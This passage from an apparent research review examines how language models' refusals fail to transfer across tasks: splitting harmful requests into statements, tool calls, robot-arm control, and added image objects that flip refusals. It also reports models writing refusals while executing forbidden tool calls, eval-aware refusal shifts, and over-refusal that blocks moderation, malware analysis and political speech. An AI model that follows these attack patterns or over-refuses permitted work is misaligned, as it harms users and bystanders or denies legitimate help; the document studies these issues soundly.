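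The tests aren't equally hard. A model could get a perfect score on direct requests by refusing everything, but a model that guessed on the judging questions would get about half of them wrong. Some models could also tell harmful answers from harmless ones better than their first scores suggested. Llama 3 chose the harmful answer 66.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but only 23.4% of the time when given three examples. Examples also improved labelling for 10 of the 13 models.

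Refusals caused some of the errors. Llama 2 13B had a 31.6% failure rate in choosing an answer, and 13.9 percentage points of that came from refusals to choose. Asking models to reason before labelling made 12 of the 13 worse. This is some evidence that working step by step was not what helped in Chu and colleagues' experiment, where models checked a text before translating it.

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with 14 models and added science questions as a control. On those questions, the models averaged 81.5% when they answered in their own words and 76.2% on multiple choice, so most of them could handle the multiple-choice format. On safety questions, every model scored at least 85% in its own words. On multiple choice, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96%, but seven of the 14 scored below 55%, and MOSS, a Chinese open model, scored 10.7%. The team concludes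 that many models had memorized a style of answering safety questions without understanding what makes an answer safe.

The control is weaker than it looks. To pass a safety question, a model had to choose the safe option in both orders of the answers, but the researchers describe no such rule for the science questions. A model that always picked the first option would fail every safety question even if it had no preference for harm. The test was also small, with only 75 safety questions, judging by the percentages.

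A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The team fine-tuned ChatGLM2 and MOSS on the correct answers to the open-ended versions of these questions. Both models then scored 100% on the open-ended versions, but on the multiple-choice versions ChatGLM2's score rose by only 12 points and MOSS's fell by 4. Training on multiple-choice versions of a different set of safety questions worked far better, raising the share of questions that ChatGLM2 got right in both forms by 69 points. The models mostly didn't transfer what they learned in one format to the other, although the multiple-choice training may also have taught ChatGLM2 how to handle two options in general.

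Newer judge models still sometimes refuse. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of refusals in English and Somali, the judge model declined to label 34 of 800 pairs of requests and responses (4.25%), so a person had to label them. Refusal was more common in some of the tests by Im and colleagues, who asked models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

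*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six leading models as judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that they often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show which judges were wrong.

### Gaps between judging and refusing

A model may recognize that a request is harmful and still carry it out. It may also refuse harmful requests but judge them poorly when asked whether they are harmful. These two failures suggest different things about what safety training achieved.

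The older benchmarks mostly found that models refused harmful requests well but judged harm badly, and the backtranslation study found the same pattern. It compared backtranslation with a simpler defence in which the model rated the harmfulness of its own answer. Against one automated attack, self-rating protected GPT-3.5 in 66% of cases and Vicuna in 32%, while backtranslation protected them in 88% and 94%. A refusal of the plain request was thus a better sign of harm than the model's own rating. The comparison somewhat favours backtranslation, because $B$ was instructed to pick the most harmful request that fitted the answer.

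More recent studies have found many cases of the opposite gap, where a model recognizes a request as harmful but complies anyway. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models disguised harmful requests and separately asked whether the requests were harmful. Qwen2.5 72B recognized all of them as harmful but responded safely to only 21%. In a second test with more kinds of disguise, Qwen2.5 7B judged the request correctly but complied in 62% of cases, and misjudged it but responded safely in 6%. Llama 3.1 8B did the first in 21% of cases and the second in 15%, so a single model can show both gaps.

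Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in agents, which are models that act through software tools. The nine models they tested recognized over 98% of risks in short abstract descriptions and 60% to 88% in full records of what an agent had done. When the models had to act in the same situations, only 5% to 26% of their actions were fully safe. More capable models were slightly better at recognizing risks in the records, but the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it was no smaller. Safe actions were rare partly because the team kept only situations where an agent had already done something risky.

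The wearable-camera benchmark from October 2026 measures both gaps in newer models. Han and colleagues asked each model what the user wanted to do and what harm could follow, and counted a request as understood if both answers were good enough. They separately recorded whether the model refused. The harmful requests were spoken and accompanied by a video, so they are closer to direct requests than to auxiliary tasks.

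| Model | Understood and refused | Understood but answered | Refused without understanding | Answered without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

The nine models in the full test refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Meta's Muse Spark accounts for part of this difference, because it understood and refused far more requests than the other models. Without it, the rates are about 40% and 23%. Each of the nine models refused more often when it understood the request, though the difference was small for Baichuan 1.5, at about 36% against 33%.

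Some refusals "without understanding" may have involved partial understanding, because a model could detect that a request was dangerous but describe the victim or the consequences too poorly to pass. The question about harm may also have led some models to detect a danger they missed when answering the user.

If a model judges correctly but doesn't refuse, it has learned enough about harm to recognize the request, but its training hasn't tied refusal to that knowledge for this kind of input. More examples of what counts as harmful would probably help little. If a model refuses correctly but judges badly, it may be refusing because the requests resemble its training prompts. It could also just be bad at the judging format, as the effect of three examples in SG-Bench suggests.

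One would expect both gaps if a model had learned to refuse prompts that resemble its safety training rather than to withhold harmful information in general.

However, the evidence that models judge harm correctly is limited because Ding et al. and Tang et al. tested recognition only on harmful or risky cases. A model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. Qwen2.5 72B's perfect score might partly reflect a tendency to answer "harmful", especially since disguised requests tend to look suspicious.

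The same distinction matters for refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates how readily a model refuses from how well its refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mainly changed how readily models refused. A safety instruction can therefore raise the refusal rate on harmful requests without making the model much better at telling which requests are harmful.

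The timing of the judgement also seems to matter. In the studies by Ding, Tang and Han and their colleagues, the models judged and acted in separate exchanges, and their actions often didn't match their judgements. When Chu and colleagues had models judge a text immediately before translating it, the two nearly always matched. The models and tasks differ between these studies, but the contrast supports Chu and colleagues' view that models don't always use their ability to recognize harm.

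Tang and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem in agents also fit this view. Adding safety guidelines to the instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of fully safe actions from 18.3% to 55.2%. The rate reached 79.6% when the model instead checked each proposed action in a separate step, working from a short abstract description of the situation.

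## Comparison cases: inferred goals and robot control

If models can recognize harm but don't always refuse, something about certain tasks must prevent refusal. Auxiliary tasks differ from direct requests in several ways at once, so studying them alone can't show which difference is responsible. Experiments in other settings, such as robot control, change different features and help separate three explanations.

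One possible explanation is that the form is unfamiliar. Safety training consists mostly of text questions and answers, so a model might not keep refusing when the harmful request calls for software commands or robot arm movements. If so, changing the form should reduce refusals about as much when the harm is obvious as when it is hidden.

Another possible explanation is that the model has to infer the harm. If so, refusal rates should stay high for any form of request in which the harm is explicit, and fall as the model has to infer more. Supplying the missing facts or allowing more time to reason should raise them again.

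The last is that the *task looks benign*. A model given an ordinary instruction may carry it out without paying much attention to what the material contains. If so, it should comply even when the harm is plainly visible, and reminding it to look for harm should restore refusal.

More than one of these can be true, and most of the experiments change more than one feature at a time.

### Goals the model has to piece together

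Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, prepared four versions of each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. One version contained the request word for word. The others split it into two, three or four statements, none of which gave the whole request. With two statements, the model only had to add them together. With three, it had to follow a chain, and with four, it also had to supply a missing linking idea. Every version ended with the same neutral instruction to combine the information. The team also scattered the statements through long book passages to test whether unrelated text made a difference.

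A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the original request, counted as unsafe. The table shows the average share of safe responses across 15 models.

| Version | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two statements that add up | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain of three statements | 54% | 43% | 41% |
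| Four statements with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Results varied widely between models, the newest of which date from late 2025. With no added text, the average over the three split versions ranged from 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. But at 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b fell to 40%, and GPT-5.2 did best at 78%.

When harmless requests were split in the same way, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the goal at least 95% of the time, so they could evidently combine the statements. But Gemini 3 Flash gave safe responses to only 2% of the harmful two-statement and three-statement versions at 64,000 tokens.

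More reasoning made responses much safer, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in inferring the harm. Averaged over the split versions and all three lengths, gpt-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 80.4% at high effort. The team also read the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of all cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. Most of the improvement came with better recognition, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused the answer.

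Safety training designed for reasoning models closed only part of the gap. The team tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and two versions of it that other researchers had trained for safety using the SafePATH and STAR-1 methods.

| Model | Safe, request stated in full | Safe, request split up | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
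| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both versions were perfectly safe when the text contained the request, but 18% and 45% of their responses were unsafe when they had to piece it together. The last column shows severe over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that tests for excessive caution. SafePATH's better result on the split requests may partly reflect a greater general tendency to refuse, but that can't fully explain it, because STAR-1 refused almost as many harmless prompts and improved much less.

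The experiment has a serious flaw as a test of inference, because the statements often contain parts of the answer, such as materials or steps, as well as parts of the question. A model given the statements mainly has to combine what is already there, which is close to summarizing, whereas the full request would require it to supply the harmful content from its own knowledge. The experiment therefore hides the goal, supplies material, and makes the task look benign all at the same time.

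The results suggest that these additions matter. With no added text, safety fell by 40 points between the full request and the easiest split, but by only 8 more between the easiest split and the hardest. For requests about computer crime, averaged over all lengths, safety was similar across the three kinds of split (31%, 36% and 31%). In 161 of the 300 sets of statements, at least one statement contained a sign of danger on its own, so the models often had a warning before they inferred anything.

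Ordinary chat provides a cleaner test of inferred harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how openly 647 requests stated their aim while keeping the aim the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 52.6% of the requests that implied their aim, 11.0% of those that stated it plainly and 1.9% of those that stated it bluntly, counting a request as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded. The requests involved no document or unusual format, so neither an unfamiliar form nor a harmless-looking operation on supplied text can explain the difference.

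### From chat to tools

Tool use tests whether safety training transfers when the form of the output changes, because a software call, such as one that sends money, replaces some or all of the written answer.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. They used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, such as a call that bypassed a required authorization. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) still led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

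The harm was no more hidden in the tool version than in chat, which supports the unfamiliar form as an explanation. But the wording also changed. The tool requests told the model which tool to use, which may have made them look like routine office work. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced unsafe calls for all five models. Of the requests it had refused in chat, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe calls on 25% without the reminders and 3% with them, while Qwen3 still made them on 39% with the reminders. One would expect this improvement if some models had not been checking requests for harm.

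A failure to notice harm can't explain every case. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that all six models tested sometimes refused in writing while making a tool call that carried out the forbidden action. Even with safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. A model that writes a refusal has presumably noticed something wrong, so in these cases the refusal applied to the text but not to the action.

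*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that handle images. It suggests that tool output may obscure the original request, or that the model may focus on describing what the tool found. In the second explanation, the description is a version of the benign-looking task.

### From chat to a robot arm

Robot control is a bigger change of form. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same five dangerous tasks through different interfaces. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google.

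One task, stabbing a baby doll lying next to a loaf of bread, was openly violent. The others sounded mundane. They were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, and a lithium power bank in water, and to pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The table gives the share of attempts refused in text and in a simulation of a two-armed robot.

| What the model does | Refusal rate |
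|---|---|
| Writes instructions for a user | 73% |
| Writes a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes code that moves the robot, without images | 25% |
| Sees camera images and positions the grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

The models refused most often when they knew they controlled a robot but only had to write a plan, so mentioning a robot didn't make them less likely to refuse. They refused less often when they had to issue the commands.

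The most useful part of the design is that the models got the same list of objects in both settings. For the burner, the toaster and the power bank, they refused to write a plan in 172 of 210 attempts, but they never refused when they controlled the grippers. They had the necessary facts, and in text they could work out what would go wrong. The inference was equally difficult in both settings, so its difficulty can't by itself explain the drop in refusals.

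The results on a physical robot were close to those in simulation. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they positioned the grippers, compared with 19% in simulation. Three models that set joint angles refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its physical trials, although it refused every request in text.

The unfamiliar form doesn't explain everything either, because it predicts a similar drop in refusals for every hazard. In the physical trials with gripper control, the models refused the burner and power-bank tasks 8 times in 254 and the toaster task never, but refused to stab the doll 70 times in 118. The two Sol models never refused to stab the doll, so the other four refused about 90% of the time. Both Claude models had been willing to write instructions for stabbing the doll, which is reasonable for a toy, but were more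 likely to refuse when they had to do it themselves. Many refusals rested on doubt about what the doll was. In 35 of the 69 that came before the robot moved, the model said the doll might be a real infant.

Sun and colleagues also found that models most often went ahead because they misidentified an object. The Sol models, for instance, mistook the doll for some kind of bag. In other cases, the model identified the objects but didn't consider the consequences. Claude Fable read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials and attempted to pour in 18 of them. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 compliant burner runs, though they raised these dangers in text. Sometimes a model recognized the harm and still went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the list of objects, refused in text to stab the doll, then attempted it in every simulated trial.

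Misidentification is a failure of vision, so it is weak evidence about refusal. The burner runs are more informative because they suggest that a model focused on a movement may never check whether the result is dangerous. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, so the models seem to have checked for harm at the start, if at all.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. Each task had a single wording, and each combination of model, task and robot interface had only five simulated trials. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the simulated trials, while labels for the physical trials came from transcripts and video. The overall drop is far too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the figures for individual models on individual tasks are rough.

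They also point out that a model may refuse more when it suspects a test, so their rates could overstate refusal in real use. If a blunt question in chat looks more like a test than a table of kitchen objects does, this could also exaggerate the gap between chat and robot control. It is unclear how much the suspicion itself matters. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the neurons most associated with a model writing that it was being tested. Refusal fell in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but the written remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from those neurons' direct contribution to refusal.

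*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) required models to correct hazards instead of refusing. It placed the hazards in simulated kitchens and gave models a written description of each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 11 models, identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them but dealt with only 60.1% while doing a chore. Qwen2.5-VL 72B identified 60.8% and dealt with 12.3%. Some of this gap is probably a lack of skill, since acting is harder than answering, but here too, recognizing a danger didn't ensure that a model would deal with it.

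### Open and hidden hazards

Robot control seems to affect hidden hazards most, so it helps to compare open and hidden hazards without changing the form. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model that plans a robot's actions from an instruction and a picture. They gave it 63 written safety rules and collected 846 unsafe tasks that it refused. Then they edited everyday objects, such as a book or an orange, into each picture one at a time and asked again, trying 20 objects per task.

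For 20.2% of the tasks, at least one object turned the refusal into compliance. On average, an object did so 5.68% of the time, compared with 0.24% for repeating the request with the original picture. Random objects worked nearly as well as objects chosen for the task, so some refusals were fragile regardless of the object.

The team had another model compare 50 tasks whose refusals never changed with the 50 whose refusals were most fragile. In the stable cases, the instruction named a severe hazard or the picture showed one. In the fragile cases, a plausible instruction and an ordinary scene were dangerous only in combination. One such task, from a set the team wrote later, is to put steel tools into a bin near a running MRI scanner.

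This comparison rests on only one model's reading of 100 tasks, but the later set of 281 tasks with hidden hazards supports it. The older Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 refused 41.6% of these tasks, compared with 64.9% of the original ones. Adding an object reversed 64.9% of its refusals on the new tasks at least once, compared with 28.9% on the original tasks. Both sets had the same form, so the need to infer the harm is a natural explanation for these differences, though the new tasks may also be less dangerous on average.

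Newer models seem to do better. ER 2 refused 78.3% of the original tasks, compared with 64.9% for ER 1.6, and the share of those refusals that an object could reverse fell from 28.9% to 20.2%. Lin and colleagues didn't test ER 2 on the hidden hazards, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to them.

### Why summarizing is a different case

There is good evidence that a task's unfamiliar form and the need to infer harm both contribute to the transfer failure, and they seem to reinforce each other when a model controls a robot. Neither explains well why a model summarizes a plainly harmful document.

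Summarizing takes place in ordinary chat, with text in and text out, and models practise it a great deal in training. Safety data may rarely include it, but that is true of most auxiliary tasks, and Llama 2 treated those tasks very differently from one another. When a document sets out dangerous instructions, the model doesn't have to infer the harm, because the instructions are explicit and it must process them closely to write the summary.

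The remaining explanation is that the task looks benign. This fits the experiment in which Chu and colleagues greatly reduced harmful translations by asking for a safety check first. But the simplest version of this explanation conflicts with the long-context results, in which the models almost always responded safely even though the instruction was neutral and the harmful request was plainly visible.

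The difference may lie in the form of the material. A harmful request resembles the prompts that models learn to refuse, wherever it appears in a long text, while a harmful document resembles an answer. Models may detect only the requests. Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it refused to summarize about three-quarters of the harmful answers it received in the 2024 experiments. If the explanation is right, it holds only for some models.

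## Developers' rules on supplied material and the cost of refusing legitimate work

A model that translates a harmful document may be failing, or it may be doing what its developer wants. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says one reason for publishing it is that a clear target helps people tell bugs from intended behavior. Under OpenAI's rule on supplied material, much of the compliance that researchers have measured is intended.

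### OpenAI's rule since 2024

The first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, barred the assistant from ever refusing to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the draft, partly explains why. A security company may want phishing emails to train a classifier that protects its customers, and a scammer may want the same emails. In another example, the ideal model refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tells a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepted that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer too, but treated this as human misuse for its usage policies to handle, not as misbehaviour by the model.

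By February 2025, OpenAI's rule allowing the model to transform material supplied by users was no longer absolute. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that month's version, lists one class of prohibited content, sexual content involving minors, which the model may not produce even by transforming what a user supplies. OpenAI put information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do serious harm) and sensitive personal data in a restricted class, which the model may transform.

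The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* keeps this division and explains the rule at length. The model may produce restricted content only when transforming material the user supplies. For instance, it may not give out a detailed drug recipe even if the question is historical, but it may translate a recipe that the user pastes in. A third class of content, such as gore, is allowed in transformations and also in contexts like news and medicine.

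OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither entry mentions the transformation rule. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The rule has therefore probably survived in substance, though its wording may have changed.

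### What the model may do with a pasted text

The October 2025 rule covers translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. It applies only to content that the user provides directly. A title or a web address isn't enough, presumably because the model would be fetching the content for someone who may not have it. The output may contain only material from the input, so the model may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or correct instructions for something harmful.

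OpenAI gives two examples of requests the model should not refuse. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and wants the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet. In a separate privacy example, the model should decline when a user asks it to gather the phone numbers and home addresses of a company's employees. That output would look much the same as the alumni spreadsheet, but the two requests are treated differently because the user supplied the alumni directory.

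The same distinction applies when the output is in another language. OpenAI treats a forbidden answer in cipher or in another language as equivalent to the plain answer. A dangerous document in German is therefore a violation if the model composed it, but not if the model translated the user's English version. A judge that sees only the output can't distinguish these cases, which is a problem for any study that runs a moderation classifier on responses and counts the flags.

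Chu and colleagues tested models on nine tasks involving supplied harmful texts. OpenAI's rule permits translating and summarizing, the two tasks with the highest harmful-response rates, but not extending a harmful text or advising on how to spread it. Whether it permits polishing depends on the edit, because the model may correct the grammar but may not improve the instructions. OpenAI lists its rules on hateful and extremist writing under sensitive content, so the same permission seems to apply to the study's hateful texts. Many of GPT-5.2's flagged translations were therefore probably what OpenAI intended, which makes its flagged extensions better evidence of failure.

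The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This makes compliance hard to interpret. A model that translates a dangerous text may have learned the exception for supplied material, or its safety training may not have generalised to translation. One test would be to ask the model to translate a set of instructions and then, separately, to translate them and supply a missing quantity. A model that had learned the exception would comply with the first request and refuse the second.

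### The argument from what the user already has

OpenAI's case for permission rests on four claims:

1. The user already has the text.
2. Transforming the text gives the user little harmful information that it didn't already contain.
3. Ordinary tools can do many of these transformations anyway.
4. Refusing would block people with good reasons, such as content moderators and the annotators who label texts.

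The argument works well for labelling a document's topic or fixing its spelling. It works less well for some of the other tasks.

Translation is a problem for the second claim, because it can make the whole document readable to a user who can't read the original, or to new readers. OpenAI's argument is based only on whether the user has the text, so it doesn't account for either possibility. OpenAI's other rules cover some of these cases, because the exception for supplied material doesn't override the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. Under that rule, the model should refuse once a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would otherwise give the same information. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but not for a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy. The model should therefore refuse a user who says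 that a translation is for recruits to an attack, but it would still translate the same text for a user who doesn't mention a purpose.

Condensing a long or obscure text is also harder to defend, because finding the parts that matter can be most of the work. The claim about ordinary tools is weaker here too, because a spelling checker or translation program can't find those parts. OpenAI's rule refers to "limited requests", which might leave room to refuse such a job, but OpenAI doesn't define the limit.

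OpenAI forbids extending a supplied text when the addition would be disallowed, but an extension can be tiny. Correcting one digit in a set of dangerous instructions could make them work, and so could rewriting an ambiguous sentence as a grammar fix. Even though a model is permitted to transform supplied material, it therefore still has to understand what the text is for and which changes would matter. Some of the experiments suggest that models carry out benign-looking tasks without checking the text. A model that does this would follow OpenAI's rule on most translations only by accident, and would break it on corrections like these.

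The ban on inferring missing parts also seems to cover the more dangerous kind of inverse task, where the user has a product and wants to know how to make it. Inferring the question a document answers would usually add nothing forbidden.

The transformation rule doesn't settle whether a model should write a prompt for a user, because the user is asking for a new text, usually to get something they don't yet have. The decision would depend on whether the prompt counts as help with something illicit.

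### The comparison with professional translators

Chu and colleagues reasonably challenge OpenAI's argument by appealing to translators' professional codes. A translator's client also has the text already and could take it to someone else, but the profession doesn't accept these facts as an excuse. If everyone who could do a harmful job reasoned that another person or program would do it anyway, nobody would refuse.

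But a translator usually knows more than a model does. A translator can find out who the client is and might reasonably translate a hateful leaflet for a court while refusing the same job for the group that prints it. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, the intended use, or what other safeguards exist. The Spec also tells the model not to ask about intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. (Such a question would mostly stop honest people, since anyone else could lie.)

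OpenAI deals with misuse outside the model, for example by blocking specific requests or monitoring for unusual activity. This suits a company that runs its own service better than one that releases models for download. A copy of Llama or Qwen on a private computer may be unmonitored, so its developer can't rely on these measures.

The disagreement also seems to depend on the kind of text. Translating a hateful leaflet gives it new readers, and the leaflet insults its targets whether or not the user could already read it. For technical instructions, the main concern is what someone can do that they couldn't do before, and OpenAI's comparison suits that concern better.

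### What refusals cost

There is good evidence that refusing blocks legitimate work, since models have refused to help moderate toxic comments, analyse malware and remove the hate from hate speech. OpenAI's rule is meant to protect these kinds of work.

Refusals can also be hard for users to interpret. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined how models respond to requests for political speech. Some refusals were brief and unexplained, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4 objected that materials criticizing a government might be used in ways it couldn't predict. That concern applies to almost anything a model writes, so it could justify refusing nearly any request. These were direct requests for new text, so they provide little evidence of how often models refuse auxiliary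 tasks.

Under OpenAI's rule, safety researchers can have a model label or translate existing harmful texts, but the model may not supply new disallowed material, even for a good cause. This makes some safety research harder, since a team that wants new examples to train a filter may have to get them elsewhere.

### Refusing more and discriminating better

A developer who wants fewer harmful responses could make the model refuse more of everything, or could make it better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates these two changes. Let $H$ be the refusal rate on harmful inputs and $F$ the refusal rate on legitimate ones. Then

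$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a rate into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.8)$ is about 0.84. The first quantity, $d'$, measures discrimination. It is 0 when a model refuses harmful and legitimate inputs equally often, and it rises as the two rates move apart. The second, $c$, is the criterion, which measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything. A lower $c$ means more refusals of both kinds.

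Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Since $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$, its $d'$ is $0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12$ and its $c$ is $-(0.84 - 1.28)/2 = 0.22$. The table compares this model with two possible successors.

| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses legitimate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| More cautious | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
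| Better at discriminating | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The two successors look identical on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, but they would behave very differently in use. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the more cautious model refuses 10 more of them than the original did, along with 990 more legitimate requests. That might be justified for requests about weapons, but it is hard to justify for requests about swear words.

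The same calculation gives a worse result for the safety-trained reasoning models that Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested on harmful requests split across a text. If $H$ is the rate of safe responses to the split requests and $F$ is the rate of refusals of harmless prompts, $d'$ is about 1.7 for the original model, 1.1 for the SafePATH version and 0.5 for the STAR-1 version. By this measure, both kinds of training made the model more inclined to refuse and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The comparison is rough, because the harmless prompts weren't split up and a safe response need not be a refusal. But the improvement on split requests doesn't show that the models got better at recognizing harm.

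The theory doesn't determine which requests are harmful, and for auxiliary tasks that is the main point in dispute. A developer has to settle it by policy before interpreting a refusal rate. In the 2024 experiments, for example, Llama 2 13B refused to translate about 90% of the harmful documents. If translating them is wrong, as Chu and colleagues would argue, then $H$ is about 90% and the model did well. If it is legitimate, as OpenAI's rule implies for most such texts, then the same refusals make $F$ about 90%.

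### What system prompts change

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, from November 2026, applies these formulas to 13 models. The researchers wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Within each family, some prompts were vague, some stated explicit conditions, and some also told the model what to do when unsure. Ten open models each received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under these prompts. Cost limited GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores mean little.

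The prompt family affected the criterion ($c$) much more than discrimination ($d'$). After setting aside the other factors, it accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ and 8% of the variation in $d'$. Average $c$ was 0.55 when the prompts told models to answer and 0.30 when they told models to refuse unsafe requests, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.37, roughly the average in the study, that drop in $c$ would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

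More explicit instructions had a similar effect. Average $c$ fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for those with a rule for uncertain cases, while $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Clear conditions mostly made models refuse more and did little to help them sort requests correctly.

The choice of model affected $d'$ far more than the prompt did. Among the models that received the full set of requests, $d'$ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Rewriting the system prompt is unlikely to fix a model near the bottom of this range.

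One family of prompts told models to treat harmful text as data, and to classify or transform it without following any instructions inside it. Some of the refusal prompts also made an exception for summarizing, translating or analysing harmful content, much like OpenAI's rule. However, refusal was measured on HarmBench and XSTest, which consist mainly of direct requests, so the results can't show whether such an exception helps a model distinguish a permitted translation from a forbidden extension.

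The labels are another weakness, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned them without seeing the requests. A person who checked 105 responses from the three proprietary models agreed with it on only 69%, and most of the disagreement was over whether a response offered safe help. The analysis also counted a clarifying question as not refusing, although a model that asks one hasn't yet helped the user. These problems make the exact values of $d'$ uncertain. The shift in $c$ is better supported, since it also appeared when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

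## Controlled training experiments on why refusal stays narrow

Safety data made up of direct requests does not specify what a model should do on other tasks. For example, a model could be asked to write a document, translate it, summarize it, label its topic, infer the question it answers, or write a prompt that would produce it. The document could contain either dangerous instructions or harmless ones, such as how to repair a bicycle, which makes twelve combinations of task and content. If the safety data only trains the model to refuse to write the dangerous version and to write the harmless one, the other ten combinations have no label.

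At least two simple rules fit this data perfectly. Under the *material rule*, the model refuses any task on dangerous material. Under the *how-to rule*, it refuses only when someone asks for the dangerous instructions themselves. Under both rules, it complies with every task on harmless material, so the last four columns of the table cover only dangerous material.

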